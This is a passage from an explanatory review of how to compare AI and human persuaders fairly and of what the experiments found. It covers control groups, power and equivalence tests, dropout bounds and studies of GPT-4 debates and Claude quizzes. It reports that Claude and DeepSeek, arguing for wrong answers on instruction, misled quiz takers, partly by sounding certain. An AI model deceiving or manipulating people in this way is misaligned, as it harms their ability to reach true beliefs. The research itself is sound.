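Knowing something about the target can also help a persuader. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an early version of the GPT-4 debate study, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave GPT-4 personal information about some of its opponents. Those people had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. A result like the first shows that an AI is the better persuader only if the human had the same information and could use it.

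### Instructions, topics and sides

The AI system and the human have to follow the same rules about lying, because a persuader who may invent facts has an unlimited supply of them. In the study of expert persuaders, inaccurate claims were associated with changes of opinion about as strongly as accurate ones. If an AI system makes things up and its human rival has promised to be honest, the comparison will exaggerate the AI's skill. Safety training can have the opposite effect, because an AI system that refuses to lie may look harmless next to a human swindler even though someone could modify it to lie.

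Even when AI and human persuaders get the same instruction, the choice of instruction can change the gap between them. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned persuaders to argue for either the right or the wrong answer to each question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over human persuaders was 3.5 percentage points when both argued for right answers and 10.3 when both argued for wrong ones. This may be partly because quiz takers working alone already got about 70% of the answers right, which left less room to push them towards the truth.

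The same problem affects opinions. Someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise only 10 points, however good the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was 8.7 pp more persuasive than humans among targets whose initial agreement was fairly low (the 25th percentile), and 3.7 pp more persuasive among those whose agreement was fairly high (the 75th). An experiment that used only popular policies would therefore probably find a smaller gap.

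Persuaders also do better on subjects they know. The debaters voted on which policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other persuader, including the AI, then had to argue for the same ones. This favoured the debaters, so the choice of positions cannot explain a result in which the AI beat them.

### Length, speed and number of turns

If each side is limited to ten messages, one can still write far more than the other. The AI systems in the study of expert persuaders wrote an average of 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. Over six replies, that comes to about 1,760 words for the AI and 320 for the debater. A time limit would not have helped the debaters, who took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI took less than one. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference in their much shorter chats, where Claude wrote about 70 words per question and human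 persuaders wrote 14.

The number of times the target meets the same persuader also matters. Claude's lead in the quiz was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, to about 4 by the tenth. Human persuaders did not become less effective. A quiz with one question would therefore have made Claude look far better than a quiz with ten. The decline was concentrated in the questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, so an honest AI might lose less of its persuasiveness over repeated meetings.

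### What the target believes about the persuader

Telling people they are talking to an AI has made the AI more persuasive in some experiments and less persuasive in others, so a difference in what people are told about their partner can bias a comparison in either direction. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner could be a person or an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell targets which they were talking to or ask them to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones.

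People can guess that they are talking to an AI even if nobody tells them, since a 300-word reply that arrives instantly is a strong clue. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write shorter, slower replies, targets rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers who use labels have to check that people believe them. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 94.6% of the participants who saw a label believed it.

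Whether to hide the source depends on what the researchers want to know. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people were more willing to act on legal advice from an LLM than from lawyers when they didn't know which was which. Hiding the source is useful for judging the advice itself, but a law firm that had to disclose its use of AI might not get the same result.

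### Normal conditions or equal ones?

It is hard to say whether researchers should remove an AI system's speed as an unfair advantage or treat it as part of what makes the system persuasive.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, discusses the same problem in research on image recognition. He distinguishes competence, which is what a mind or machine knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests that poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. To test whether a difference between people and machines has a similar cause, Firestone suggests giving machines human limits or giving people machine limits.

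He adds that equal treatment is sometimes impossible or pointless. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning might give stickers to children and money to adults, because each group has to want the reward. Offering a human persuader a bonus while giving an LLM a well-written prompt is a similar adjustment.

Both kinds of comparison are useful. Suppose a campaigner raises support for the road charge by 7 pp and an AI system raises it by 12 pp, but the AI also raises it by only 7 pp when it has to write at her speed and keep its messages as short as hers. The campaign has no reason to limit its AI this way, so it would gain 5 pp per conversation by using it. A psychologist who wants to know why the AI does better would be more interested in the limited version, because it suggests that the AI's advantage comes from how much it writes.

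The campaign needs both comparisons. It would wrongly conclude that the AI had no advantage if it saw only the equalised one, and with only the comparison under normal conditions, it might spend money teaching its staff rhetoric when they needed a library of prepared answers. Hackenburg and colleagues ran both comparisons, and for the equalised one they limited one AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length.

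Equalising one feature often changes others. For example, slowing an AI's replies also makes it seem more human, which could make it more or less persuasive regardless of how much it writes. Researchers can reduce this problem by varying speed and length separately, but each extra version needs more targets.

### Choosing a control group

The choice of control group changes how large an effect looks. In this invented example, targets who talk to an AI end with an average rating of 62 and those who talk to a person end with 58:

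| What the control group does | Its final average | Effect of the AI | Effect of the person | AI's effect divided by the person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51 | 11 pp | 7 pp | 1.6 |
| Chats about a neutral subject | 53 | 9 pp | 5 pp | 1.8 |
| Reads a leaflet in favour of the policy | 56 | 6 pp | 2 pp | 3.0 |

The AI leads by 4 percentage points in every row because the same control average is subtracted from both effects, but the ratio of the two effects nearly doubles. A claim that an AI is "three times as persuasive" as a person may therefore depend heavily on the control group.

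The effect being measured depends on what the control group does. In the quiz experiment, the control group took the quiz alone, so the comparison measures the full effect of having a partner who is trying to persuade you. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control groups chatted with an LLM about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners, so the results exclude any effect of simply having a chat. If the control group reads a leaflet instead, the comparison measures what a conversation adds to written arguments. When the leaflet is persuasive, the AI can appear to have almost no effect even though it has persuaded many people.

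Using different control groups for the AI and the humans is riskier than using the wrong one for both. Suppose one study compares an AI with no contact and finds an effect of 11 pp, while another compares canvassers with a neutral conversation and finds 5 pp. The AI would seem to be ahead by 6 pp, but if the neutral conversation itself has an effect of 2 pp, the true difference is 4 pp. This mistake is easy to make because many canvassing studies use a neutral conversation as their control.

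### Opinions, intentions and actions

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people how persuasive a message was, whether they agree with it or what they intend to do, or by observing what they actually do. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies comparing LLMs with people, which used several of these measures. They warn that ratings of a message may exaggerate its real influence, partly because people like to give answers that make them look good. When a study reported more than one outcome, they used the one closest to a real change in belief or behaviour.

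Hölbling and colleagues found that, on average, LLMs and people were almost equally persuasive. The studies tested models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old. Their results varied widely, and about three quarters of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The model, the subject and whether people could reply seemed to explain most of the variation, but with only 12 results to analyse, the researchers could not reliably separate the effects of these factors.

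The petition experiments are the best evidence on how far opinions predict actions. To sign, people who said they were willing had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and click a button. Hackenburg and colleagues counted only those who finished. Compared with neutral chats, conversations with the AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

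The first experiment also measured other actions. People who talked to the AI about the petition donated 4.9 pp more of a bonus to the organisation behind it, and were 11.3 pp more likely to let that organisation keep money they had raised rather than send it to another charity. The smallest effect was on a dull task in which each click earned the organisation 3p. Talking to the AI added an average of 2.3 clicks out of a possible 100, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded.

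Facts seem to change people's opinions more than their actions, which may be why changes in opinion predicted signing so poorly. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, changes in support for the petition correlated strongly with how much people said they had learned (0.87), but signing did not (−0.15). Telling the AI to argue with facts about the petition raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts. The effects on signing were almost the same, at about 12 and 13 percentage points respectively.

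These correlations compare versions of an AI with one another. No human persuaders took part, so we can't conclude that people who are worse than an AI at changing opinions would be better than it at collecting signatures.

A fair test also has to let people do what they are good at. Street fundraisers are practised at getting donations, so a study that tests them only on changing policy opinions may underrate them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested canvassers from a fundraising firm on both policy opinions and donations. For the donation task, they chose Save the Children, for which the firm had raised money from 2016 to 2023, and changed the AI's instructions to suit the task.

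Finally, the result can depend on when researchers measure it. Among targets in the same study who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's lead over human persuaders had fallen from 5.6 to 1.5 percentage points.

### Answering to please the researcher

People in a study can often guess what the researchers hope to find, and some will answer accordingly. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Someone who has just spent 14 minutes reading arguments for a policy may rate it higher because the researchers seem to want that. Giving the control group a neutral chat does not correct for this, because a neutral chat doesn't hint at which answer the researchers want.

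If targets try equally hard to please after talking to a person and after talking to an AI, both measured effects will be too large, but the gap between them will be accurate. However, targets may try harder in one case than in the other. Some people might feel ruder ignoring a person's efforts, which would raise the human baseline. An AI's long, one-sided replies could make the study's purpose more obvious, which would exaggerate the AI's effect.

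Researchers can make demand effects less likely by asking for real money or by hiding the link between the conversation and the survey, as Broockman and Kalla did in their canvassing experiments. They can also repeat the survey much later. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as participants trying to please the researchers. This is a good argument about the part of the effect that lasted, but only 14% of the AI's original effect did, and demand effects could still have contributed to the rest.

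### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge these biases only if researchers describe both sides of the comparison. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) found that studies comparing people with machines often left out basic facts, such as how many people took part and how the researchers recruited them. One claim that a machine had beaten humans at classifying images was based on the work of a single person.

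Cowley and colleagues recommend designing the test around the differences between people and machines, giving both the same or closely matched trials, and following normal practices in psychology, such as running a pilot study. Fatigue is one difference to plan for, because a person holding twenty conversations in a row may tire and an LLM will not. In the study of expert persuaders, however, the humans did not become less effective as they went on. Trials are harder to match in persuasion than in image recognition because no two conversations are alike, so researchers instead have to assign targets to persuaders at random and use the same topics.

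AI companies have more detailed guidance for another kind of test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a company should report when it tests a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. For a human baseline, the company should state:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty
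- any differences between the human test and the AI test
- how much time they had and what resources they could use
- how it motivated them, and any signs that they did not try

McCaslin and colleagues warn that if people have too little time or reason to try, the baseline will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. Under their standard, a company with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. It should also disclose how it prompted the model and which safeguards were active. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' model reports from that spring against the standard and found noticeable gaps.

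The outcome of persuasion depends on a second person, so readers of a report on it also need to know what the targets believed about their partner, what the control group did, and who chose the topics. They need to know how long and how fast each side's replies were on average, and whether either side was free to lie.

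## How many persuaders and targets does a baseline study need?

Suppose the road-charge campaign asks five of its canvassers to talk to 200 voters each, while its AI system talks to another 1,000. If one of the canvassers is unusually persuasive, her 200 conversations will raise the human average, and a different five canvassers might have produced a different result. The 1,000 human conversations show fairly precisely how persuasive these five people are, but they give a much less precise estimate for canvassers in general, because the campaign sampled only five.

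This matters only if the campaign wants to generalise beyond these particular canvassers. If it is deciding whether to replace them, they are the whole population of interest. Similarly, 1,000 conversations with one version of an LLM are evidence about that version, and a claim about AI in general would need evidence from several.

### Allowing for persuaders, targets and topics

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes the same problem in research on depression. Some patients see therapists who use a new treatment, and others see therapists who use the standard one. A researcher who compares the patients and ignores the therapists may credit the treatment with a difference caused by a few better therapists. Judd and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis produces far too many false positives, and think it explains many failures to replicate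 psychological findings.

The usual solution is a statistical model with crossed random effects. A random effect is a separate adjustment for each member of a sample. For example, the model might estimate that one canvasser is 2 points more persuasive than average, and that one voter tends to give ratings 10 points higher than other people do. Researchers use the spread of these adjustments to estimate how much the result might change with different canvassers or voters. "Crossed" means that each persuader talks to many targets and a target can meet several persuaders, so the model has to separate the persuader's effect from the target's.

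Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for differences among both persuaders and targets in their study of expert persuaders. The first three experiments included 16,088 conversations with 4,055 targets. For the ten policy topics, by contrast, their model adjusted for average differences but did not treat the topics as a sample of all possible policies.

Treating the topics as a sample would not have solved the problem, because the debaters had chosen them. The research-methods blog Data Colada points out that advice to use many examples often assumes that any set of examples is representative.

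### The variance formula

If we leave topics aside and each target has one conversation, the approximate variance of the difference between the AI's effect and the average human's is:

variance = 2σ² ÷ n + τ² ÷ k

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome among targets, after any adjustment for their starting ratings, and n is the number of conversations in each group. τ is the standard deviation of the human persuaders' true effects, and k is the number of human persuaders. The first term has a 2 because both groups of targets add uncertainty. The second term has no 2 because the study is about one specific AI system.

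The standard error is the square root of the variance, and is roughly how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth by chance. If the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors, a study has an 80% chance of detecting it, which researchers call 80% power.

Suppose σ is 20 points, n is 1,000 and τ is 3 points. Ignoring the variation between persuaders leaves only the first term, 2 × 400 ÷ 1,000 = 0.8, and gives a standard error of 0.89 points. With 20 persuaders, the second term adds 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45, which raises the standard error to 1.12 points.

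| Human persuaders | Conversations per group | Standard error | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored in the analysis | 1,000 | 0.89 | 2.5 pp |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.61 | 4.5 pp |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.12 | 3.1 pp |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.94 | 2.6 pp |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.73 | 2.0 pp |

Holding ten times as many conversations with the same 20 persuaders would cut the first term to 0.08 but leave the second at 0.45. Even an unlimited number of conversations with these persuaders could not bring the standard error below 0.67. Judd and colleagues say this limit surprises many researchers, who assume they can reach any level of power by adding participants. The figures for five persuaders are slightly optimistic, because the formula treats τ as known and five people are too few to estimate it well.

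Ignoring differences between persuaders becomes more misleading as a study adds conversations without adding persuaders. If the AI and the average canvasser are equally persuasive, a sound analysis will find a significant difference 5% of the time. With 20 persuaders and 1,000 conversations per group, an analysis that ignores differences between persuaders finds a significant difference about 12% of the time. With the same 20 persuaders and 10,000 conversations per group, that rises to about 45%, because the reported standard error keeps shrinking while the true standard error hardly changes.

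### How much do persuaders differ?

The value of 3 points is an assumption. If human persuaders have an average effect of 6 points, it implies that they vary about as much, relative to their average, as the campaign advertisements that Swayable tested. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a much smaller value, about 0.7 points, when they pooled the different types of human persuader. If that estimate is right, even five persuaders would give a standard error of only 0.95 points in the example.

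Researchers still need many persuaders to find this out, and the estimate is rough. For the elite debaters alone, the estimated variation was zero, probably because the differences among the 56 debaters were too small to measure. People may also differ more in persuasiveness in doorstep conversations than in text chats.

The number of persuaders of each type ranged from 132 ordinary adults, with about 8 conversations each, to 19 canvassers, with about 51 each. The result for canvassers therefore depends most on the variation between persuaders being small. McCaslin and colleagues recommend using a power calculation to choose the size of a human baseline. Hackenburg and colleagues instead recruited as many people as they could, aiming for about 1,000 conversations with each type of human persuader. This was enough to detect the AI's large lead, but could have missed a lead of one or two points.

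Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each of 354 quiz takers a different human persuader. The variation among quiz takers therefore included the differences among persuaders, so a simple comparison accounted for them. The researchers gave each quiz taker a single score for all ten questions because one person's ten answers are not independent. Claude's overall lead was 7.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.7 to 10.6. Because each persuader had only one partner, this design can't show which persuaders are good.

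### "No significant difference" does not mean "equal"

If the campaign could afford only 200 conversations per group, with 20 canvassers, the standard error would be 2.1 pp. If the AI came out 1 pp ahead, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to 5 pp. The difference would not be significant, but the AI could still be 5 pp more persuasive. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal. In almost all of them, the authors had only failed to find a significant effect.

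An equivalence test can show that the difference between AI and human persuaders is too small to matter, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. The researchers first choose a margin, such as 2 percentage points in either direction. They then test whether the data rule out an AI lead at least that large, and do the same for a human lead. If the data rule out both, the researchers can call AI and humans equally persuasive for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

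They have to fix the margin before seeing the data, or they could pick one just wide enough to succeed. It should reflect what matters in practice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from research on back pain, where patients mark their pain on a line 100 mm long. They say they feel slightly better once their mark has moved 9 mm. The campaign could set its margin at the smallest lead that would justify switching to AI.

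A study needs more people to test for equivalence within a narrower margin. According to Lakens, a margin of 0.1 standard deviations requires 1,713 people per group for 80% power, assuming the true difference is zero. If the standard deviation is 20 pp, that margin is 2 pp, and doubling it to 4 pp reduces the requirement to 429 people per group.

Those numbers don't account for differences between persuaders. If τ is 3, a study with 100 human persuaders would need about 2,100 conversations per group to show equivalence within 2 pp, and a study with 20 would need about 47,000. With 19 or fewer persuaders, no number of conversations would be enough.

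Hackenburg and colleagues found a difference of 0.0 pp between debaters who had received extra coaching and an AI limited to human speed and message length. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 1.6, which implies a 90% interval of about −1.4 to 1.3. The result would count as equivalence with a margin of 2 pp but not with a margin of 1 pp. Hölbling and colleagues found an average difference of almost zero across seven studies, also with a narrow interval, but an average can be close to zero even if AI wins clearly in some settings and loses in others.

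### Finding the best persuaders

A claim that AI is more persuasive than the best people requires an estimate of how persuasive those people are, and the highest score in an experiment is usually an overestimate. Suppose 100 people have true effects that average 5 pp, with a standard deviation of 3 pp, and each talks to ten targets. With so few conversations, each person's score has a standard error of 6.3 pp. The top score will typically be about 23 pp, but the person who got it will typically have a true effect of only about 8 pp. The best persuader is probably someone else, with a true effect of about 12.5 pp.

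In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate the errors that this example combines. The top score overstates the winner's effect by about 14 points and the best person's by about 10. Choosing the winner instead of the best person reduces the effect by about 4 points.

Shrinkage corrects for luck by moving each score towards the group average. The share of the distance from the average that a score keeps is:

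share kept = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ² ÷ m)

where m is the number of conversations that person had. With ten conversations, the share is 9 ÷ (9 + 40), or about 18%, so a score of 23 becomes about 8. With 100 conversations it would be 69%. If τ were only 0.7, ten conversations would justify keeping about 1%, and everyone's estimate would be almost the same.

Shrinkage usually assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. It therefore lowers the estimate for a rare, exceptional persuader as much as for someone who was merely lucky, so low estimates after shrinkage are weak evidence that no exceptional persuader exists. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated each persuader's effect both with and without shrinkage. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on choosing winners from experiments with many treatments, calls shrinkage a partial correction.

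Testing the winners again is better, because their luck won't carry over. If the ten highest scorers in the example each talked to 100 new targets, their average would fall from about 17 pp to about 7 pp. The new average would be an unbiased estimate of how persuasive those ten people are, and it doesn't require assuming a bell curve. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar when they invited the top tenth of a persuasion tournament to compete against AI in a new experiment.

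Researchers who can't run a second experiment can split their data, using one part to choose the winner and the other to measure the winner's effect. They can then swap the parts and average the results, which is called cross-fitting. Berman and colleagues found in simulations that cross-fitting removed bias best when the options were similar, while uncorrected scores did best when the options were very different. Picking the highest raw score worked well when the goal was to decide whom to hire, rather than to estimate how much to expect from them.

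### When targets drop out

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they may differ by the final question. If a pushy canvasser annoys sceptical voters into leaving the study, he will look more persuasive than he is, because only the voters who remain are counted. *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded* (Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers, 2016) found that canvassing meant to persuade Wisconsin voters during the 2008 presidential election made infrequent voters less likely to answer a follow-up survey.

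In the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5.0% of targets matched with a partner gave no final answer. In the first two experiments, targets were more likely to drop out of the human groups than the AI and control groups. The researchers checked their results using the method in Lee's *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2008), which calculates how much unequal dropout could have changed an effect.

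Suppose 1,000 targets talk to an AI and 1,000 to a person, and 970 in the AI group and 920 in the other group answer the final question. The AI group then has 50 extra people who would have left if they had talked to a person. We don't know which 50 they are, so Lee's method calculates the AI's lead twice, once without the 50 highest ratings in the AI group and once without the 50 lowest. The first calculation gives the lowest plausible estimate of the lead, and the second gives the highest. If the original lead was 5 pp and the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, the bounds are about 2.8 and 7.2 pp.

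A more cautious method assumes the worst about every missing answer. If the people who answered gave average ratings of 60 in the AI group and 55 in the human group, the lowest estimate comes from giving everyone missing from the AI group a rating of 0 and everyone missing from the human group a rating of 100. The AI's lead could then be anywhere from −0.4 to 10.6 pp. The methods can differ much more than this, as in Lee's study of how an American job-training programme affected wages, which are missing for people without jobs. After four years, his method put the effect between −3.7% and 11.2%, while the worst-case bounds were −75% and 80%.

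Lee's bounds are narrower because they assume that the type of persuader affects dropout in only one direction. In the example, this means that anyone who would finish a conversation with a person would also finish one with the AI. That assumption fails if some people would quit only when faced with a pushy canvasser and others only when faced with a chatbot's long replies. The two groups could then lose equal numbers of different kinds of people, and the bounds would wrongly imply that dropout had not biased the comparison. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead remained above zero even at Lee's lower bound. Dropout is therefore unlikely to explain that lead, unless many people would have stayed for a human persuader but not for the AI.

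## What did comparisons with ordinary people and campaign messages find?

The people researchers first compared with LLMs were mostly ordinary adults recruited online, who are cheaper and easier to find than professional persuaders. Other researchers compared LLMs with videos and advertisements. The experiments ran from late 2022 to late 2025. AI companies have since replaced nearly all the models tested, so the older results are mainly of historical interest.

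### Single written messages

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run in November and December 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. In the first, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages in favour of banning smoking in public places. Fifty members of the public, all of whom already leaned towards a ban, wrote messages from the same instructions, with a $100 bonus for the most persuasive one. Other participants then read a message by GPT-3, a message by a person, or one on an unrelated subject. The second experiment did the same with GPT-3.5 and a ban on assault weapons.

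| Policy | Effect of AI messages | Effect of human messages | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.6 pp | 3.4 pp | 0.3 pp (−1.6 to 2.1) |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.8 pp | 2.4 pp | −0.5 pp (−1.7 to 0.7) |

These effects are small, about the usual size for political messages, and neither the AI nor the human messages were clearly more persuasive. On assault weapons, the interval suggests that an AI lead of even 1 percentage point is unlikely.

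Bai and colleagues also showed people five AI messages and asked them to pick the one most likely to persuade. Across both experiments, the chosen messages did about 0.9 pp better than unselected AI messages, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. A campaign would probably use an LLM this way, since someone would normally read a leaflet before printing thousands of copies.

About 94% of those who read an AI message in the second experiment thought a human had written it, so beliefs about AI can't have mattered much. Readers still thought the AI's messages came from someone better informed and less angry, and the human messages from someone who told more vivid stories.

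The writers were laypeople, and Bai and colleagues say political consultants might have done better. The format also kept the LLM from answering a reader's objections, which it can do in a conversation.

### Debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 Americans each debated either GPT-4 or another participant between December 2023 and April 2024. Software randomly chose the sides and the question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debater made an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion, which took about ten minutes altogether. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

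In half of the debates, the opponent also saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers took debates between two people without this information as the baseline, and estimated how much each alternative changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent:

| Opponent | Had personal information | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
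|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only GPT-4 with personal information did significantly better than the baseline. People given the same information did no better than people without it, though they had little time to work out how to use it.

#### What the 64% means

News reports about the debates usually said that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. That figure comes from the first row of the table, where odds that are 81.2% higher are 1.812 times as high, and 1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%.

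If two people started with the same opinion, and one debated GPT-4 while the other debated a person, the one who debated GPT-4 would agree more with their opponent afterwards in 64.4% of such pairs, excluding ties. In this comparison, GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent and the human debater had none. The figure would be 50% if GPT-4 and people were equally persuasive.

Ties are common on a five-point scale. If 40% of pairs tied, GPT-4 would win about 39% of all pairs and the human about 21%. The Scimex press summary *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* left out the condition about ties. Gizmodo reported that the AI was "64.4% more persuasive", which is a different claim. An AI that moved people by 10.1 points when humans moved them by 10 would be only 1% more persuasive, but it could win 64% of the untied pairs if its advantage were consistent enough. The figure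 also doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64% of its opponents.

The experiment couldn't show how much more persuasive GPT-4 was in percentage terms, because it had no control group that skipped the debate. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue rather than their opponent's. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore reflect how well it countered participants' tendency to persuade themselves. A simpler analysis put the lead at 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

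#### Did the personal information help?

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found an error in the calculation behind the original paper's report that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it. Many people had taken that result as evidence that AI could tailor arguments to individual voters. The corrected estimate is that the information raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 with personal information still did better than people without it, but we can't tell how much of its success came from the information.

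The human baseline was also fairly weak. Participants earned a flat €2.50, and many had to defend a position they didn't hold. But lack of conviction probably doesn't explain the result. GPT-4 with personal information still did better than human opponents who already agreed with their assigned side, although the estimate was very imprecise.

The researchers had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote longer texts, so greater length doesn't explain why it won either.

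### The quiz with money at stake

Liu and colleagues set a harder test by paying persuaders who succeeded. The 1,242 participants in their first experiment were 354 persuaders and 888 quiz takers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The quiz had ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Persuaders argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

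Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. These compliance rates include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway, so the table also shows how much each persuader changed the share of right answers, compared with people who took the quiz alone.

| Persuader argued for | Complied with Claude | Complied with a person | Claude's effect on accuracy | Person's effect on accuracy |
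|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | +12.2 pp | +7.8 pp |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | −15.1 pp | −7.8 pp |

People working alone got nearly 30% of the questions wrong, so the 35.4% compliance with a deceptive person overstates that person's influence. Judged by accuracy, Claude was about 1.6 times as effective as people at helping quiz takers and 1.9 times as effective at misleading them. These ratios are rough, partly because compliance was 88.6% but accuracy was 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer, though one would expect them to be the same.

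Quiz takers still rejected Claude's wrong answers more than half of the time. They also had little reason to resist, because few people mind changing their answer to a trivia question. People might defend an opinion about gun control much harder.

#### Why Claude's lead shrank

Quiz takers became less willing to follow Claude over the ten questions. To understand why, Liu and colleagues looked at people who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and who had presumably noticed that Claude was unreliable. Their compliance on later questions was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% for those who hadn't had this experience.

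People who notice a false claim may be more sceptical to begin with, but that alone would probably have produced a similar gap among those who caught a human persuader being wrong, and there was almost none (59.1% compared with 60.0%). One possible reason is that quiz takers expected Claude to be wrong less often than other participants, though they didn't know for certain which they were talking to.

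#### Length and confidence

Liu and colleagues tested whether Claude did better than human persuaders because it wrote about five times as much. Writing more was associated with compliance when they examined it alone, but not clearly after they controlled for other features of the writing. The most robust predictor was Claude's use of words such as "absolutely" and "definitely", which suggests that it outperformed humans partly by sounding certain.

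This evidence is weak because nobody randomly assigned persuaders to write confidently. It also fits poorly with the second experiment, in which DeepSeek v3 used confident words more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

#### The follow-up with DeepSeek

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned quiz takers to DeepSeek or to work alone. Because this experiment had no human persuaders, they compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only the trivia and illusion questions that appeared in both quizzes. Quiz takers complied with DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and with people 59.3% of the time, which was not a significant difference. When the persuaders argued for wrong answers, quiz takers complied significantly more often with DeepSeek (34.7%) than with people (28.2%).

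The human results came from an earlier group of participants, so some of these differences could be due to who took part. The comparison with people working alone is more reliable. In that comparison, DeepSeek lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers. DeepSeek clearly misled people, but the evidence that it did so better than a person is weaker than it is for Claude.

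### Campaign videos and advertisements

Campaigns reach far more voters with videos than with conversations, so *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs with videos featuring people. The first experiment asked 5,198 Americans about immigration, including whether immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Some participants discussed the tuition question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that these immigrants should qualify. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. A control group watched a video on another subject.

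To make both Claude and the video persuasive, the researchers based Claude's instructions on training materials from deep canvassing and chose a teacher's video that had worked well in earlier research. Claude raised support for immigrants by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35, or about 9 pp each on a scale from 0 to 100. Five weeks later, both effects were still about 5 pp.

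Few campaigns can get voters to watch a three-minute video, so the second experiment used real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It had 5,267 participants and covered immigration, transgender people's use of public toilets, and the minimum wage. The advertisements outperformed the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.06 points on the five-point scale, which was statistically significant but equivalent to only 1.5 percentage points. There was no detectable difference in the share of people who supported each policy.

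Chen and colleagues also estimated that an LLM would cost a campaign $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The estimate depends on how much it costs to get voters to start a conversation, and an LLM can be cheaper without being more persuasive. The researchers thought that traditional campaigning was still much easier to do on a large scale.

News coverage may have made this look like two studies. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the study has now appeared in the Journal of Experimental Political Science, which Cambridge University Press publishes. Metro's *Onderzoek*, a Dutch news story, credits University of Cambridge researchers with an experiment on immigration in which two groups talked to an AI, one watched a video of a person and one watched a neutral video. The first experiment had the same four groups,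 and its two AI groups differed only in whether Claude said it was human. The Dutch story is almost certainly about the same work, which was done by researchers at Yale, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

#### Newer models pull ahead

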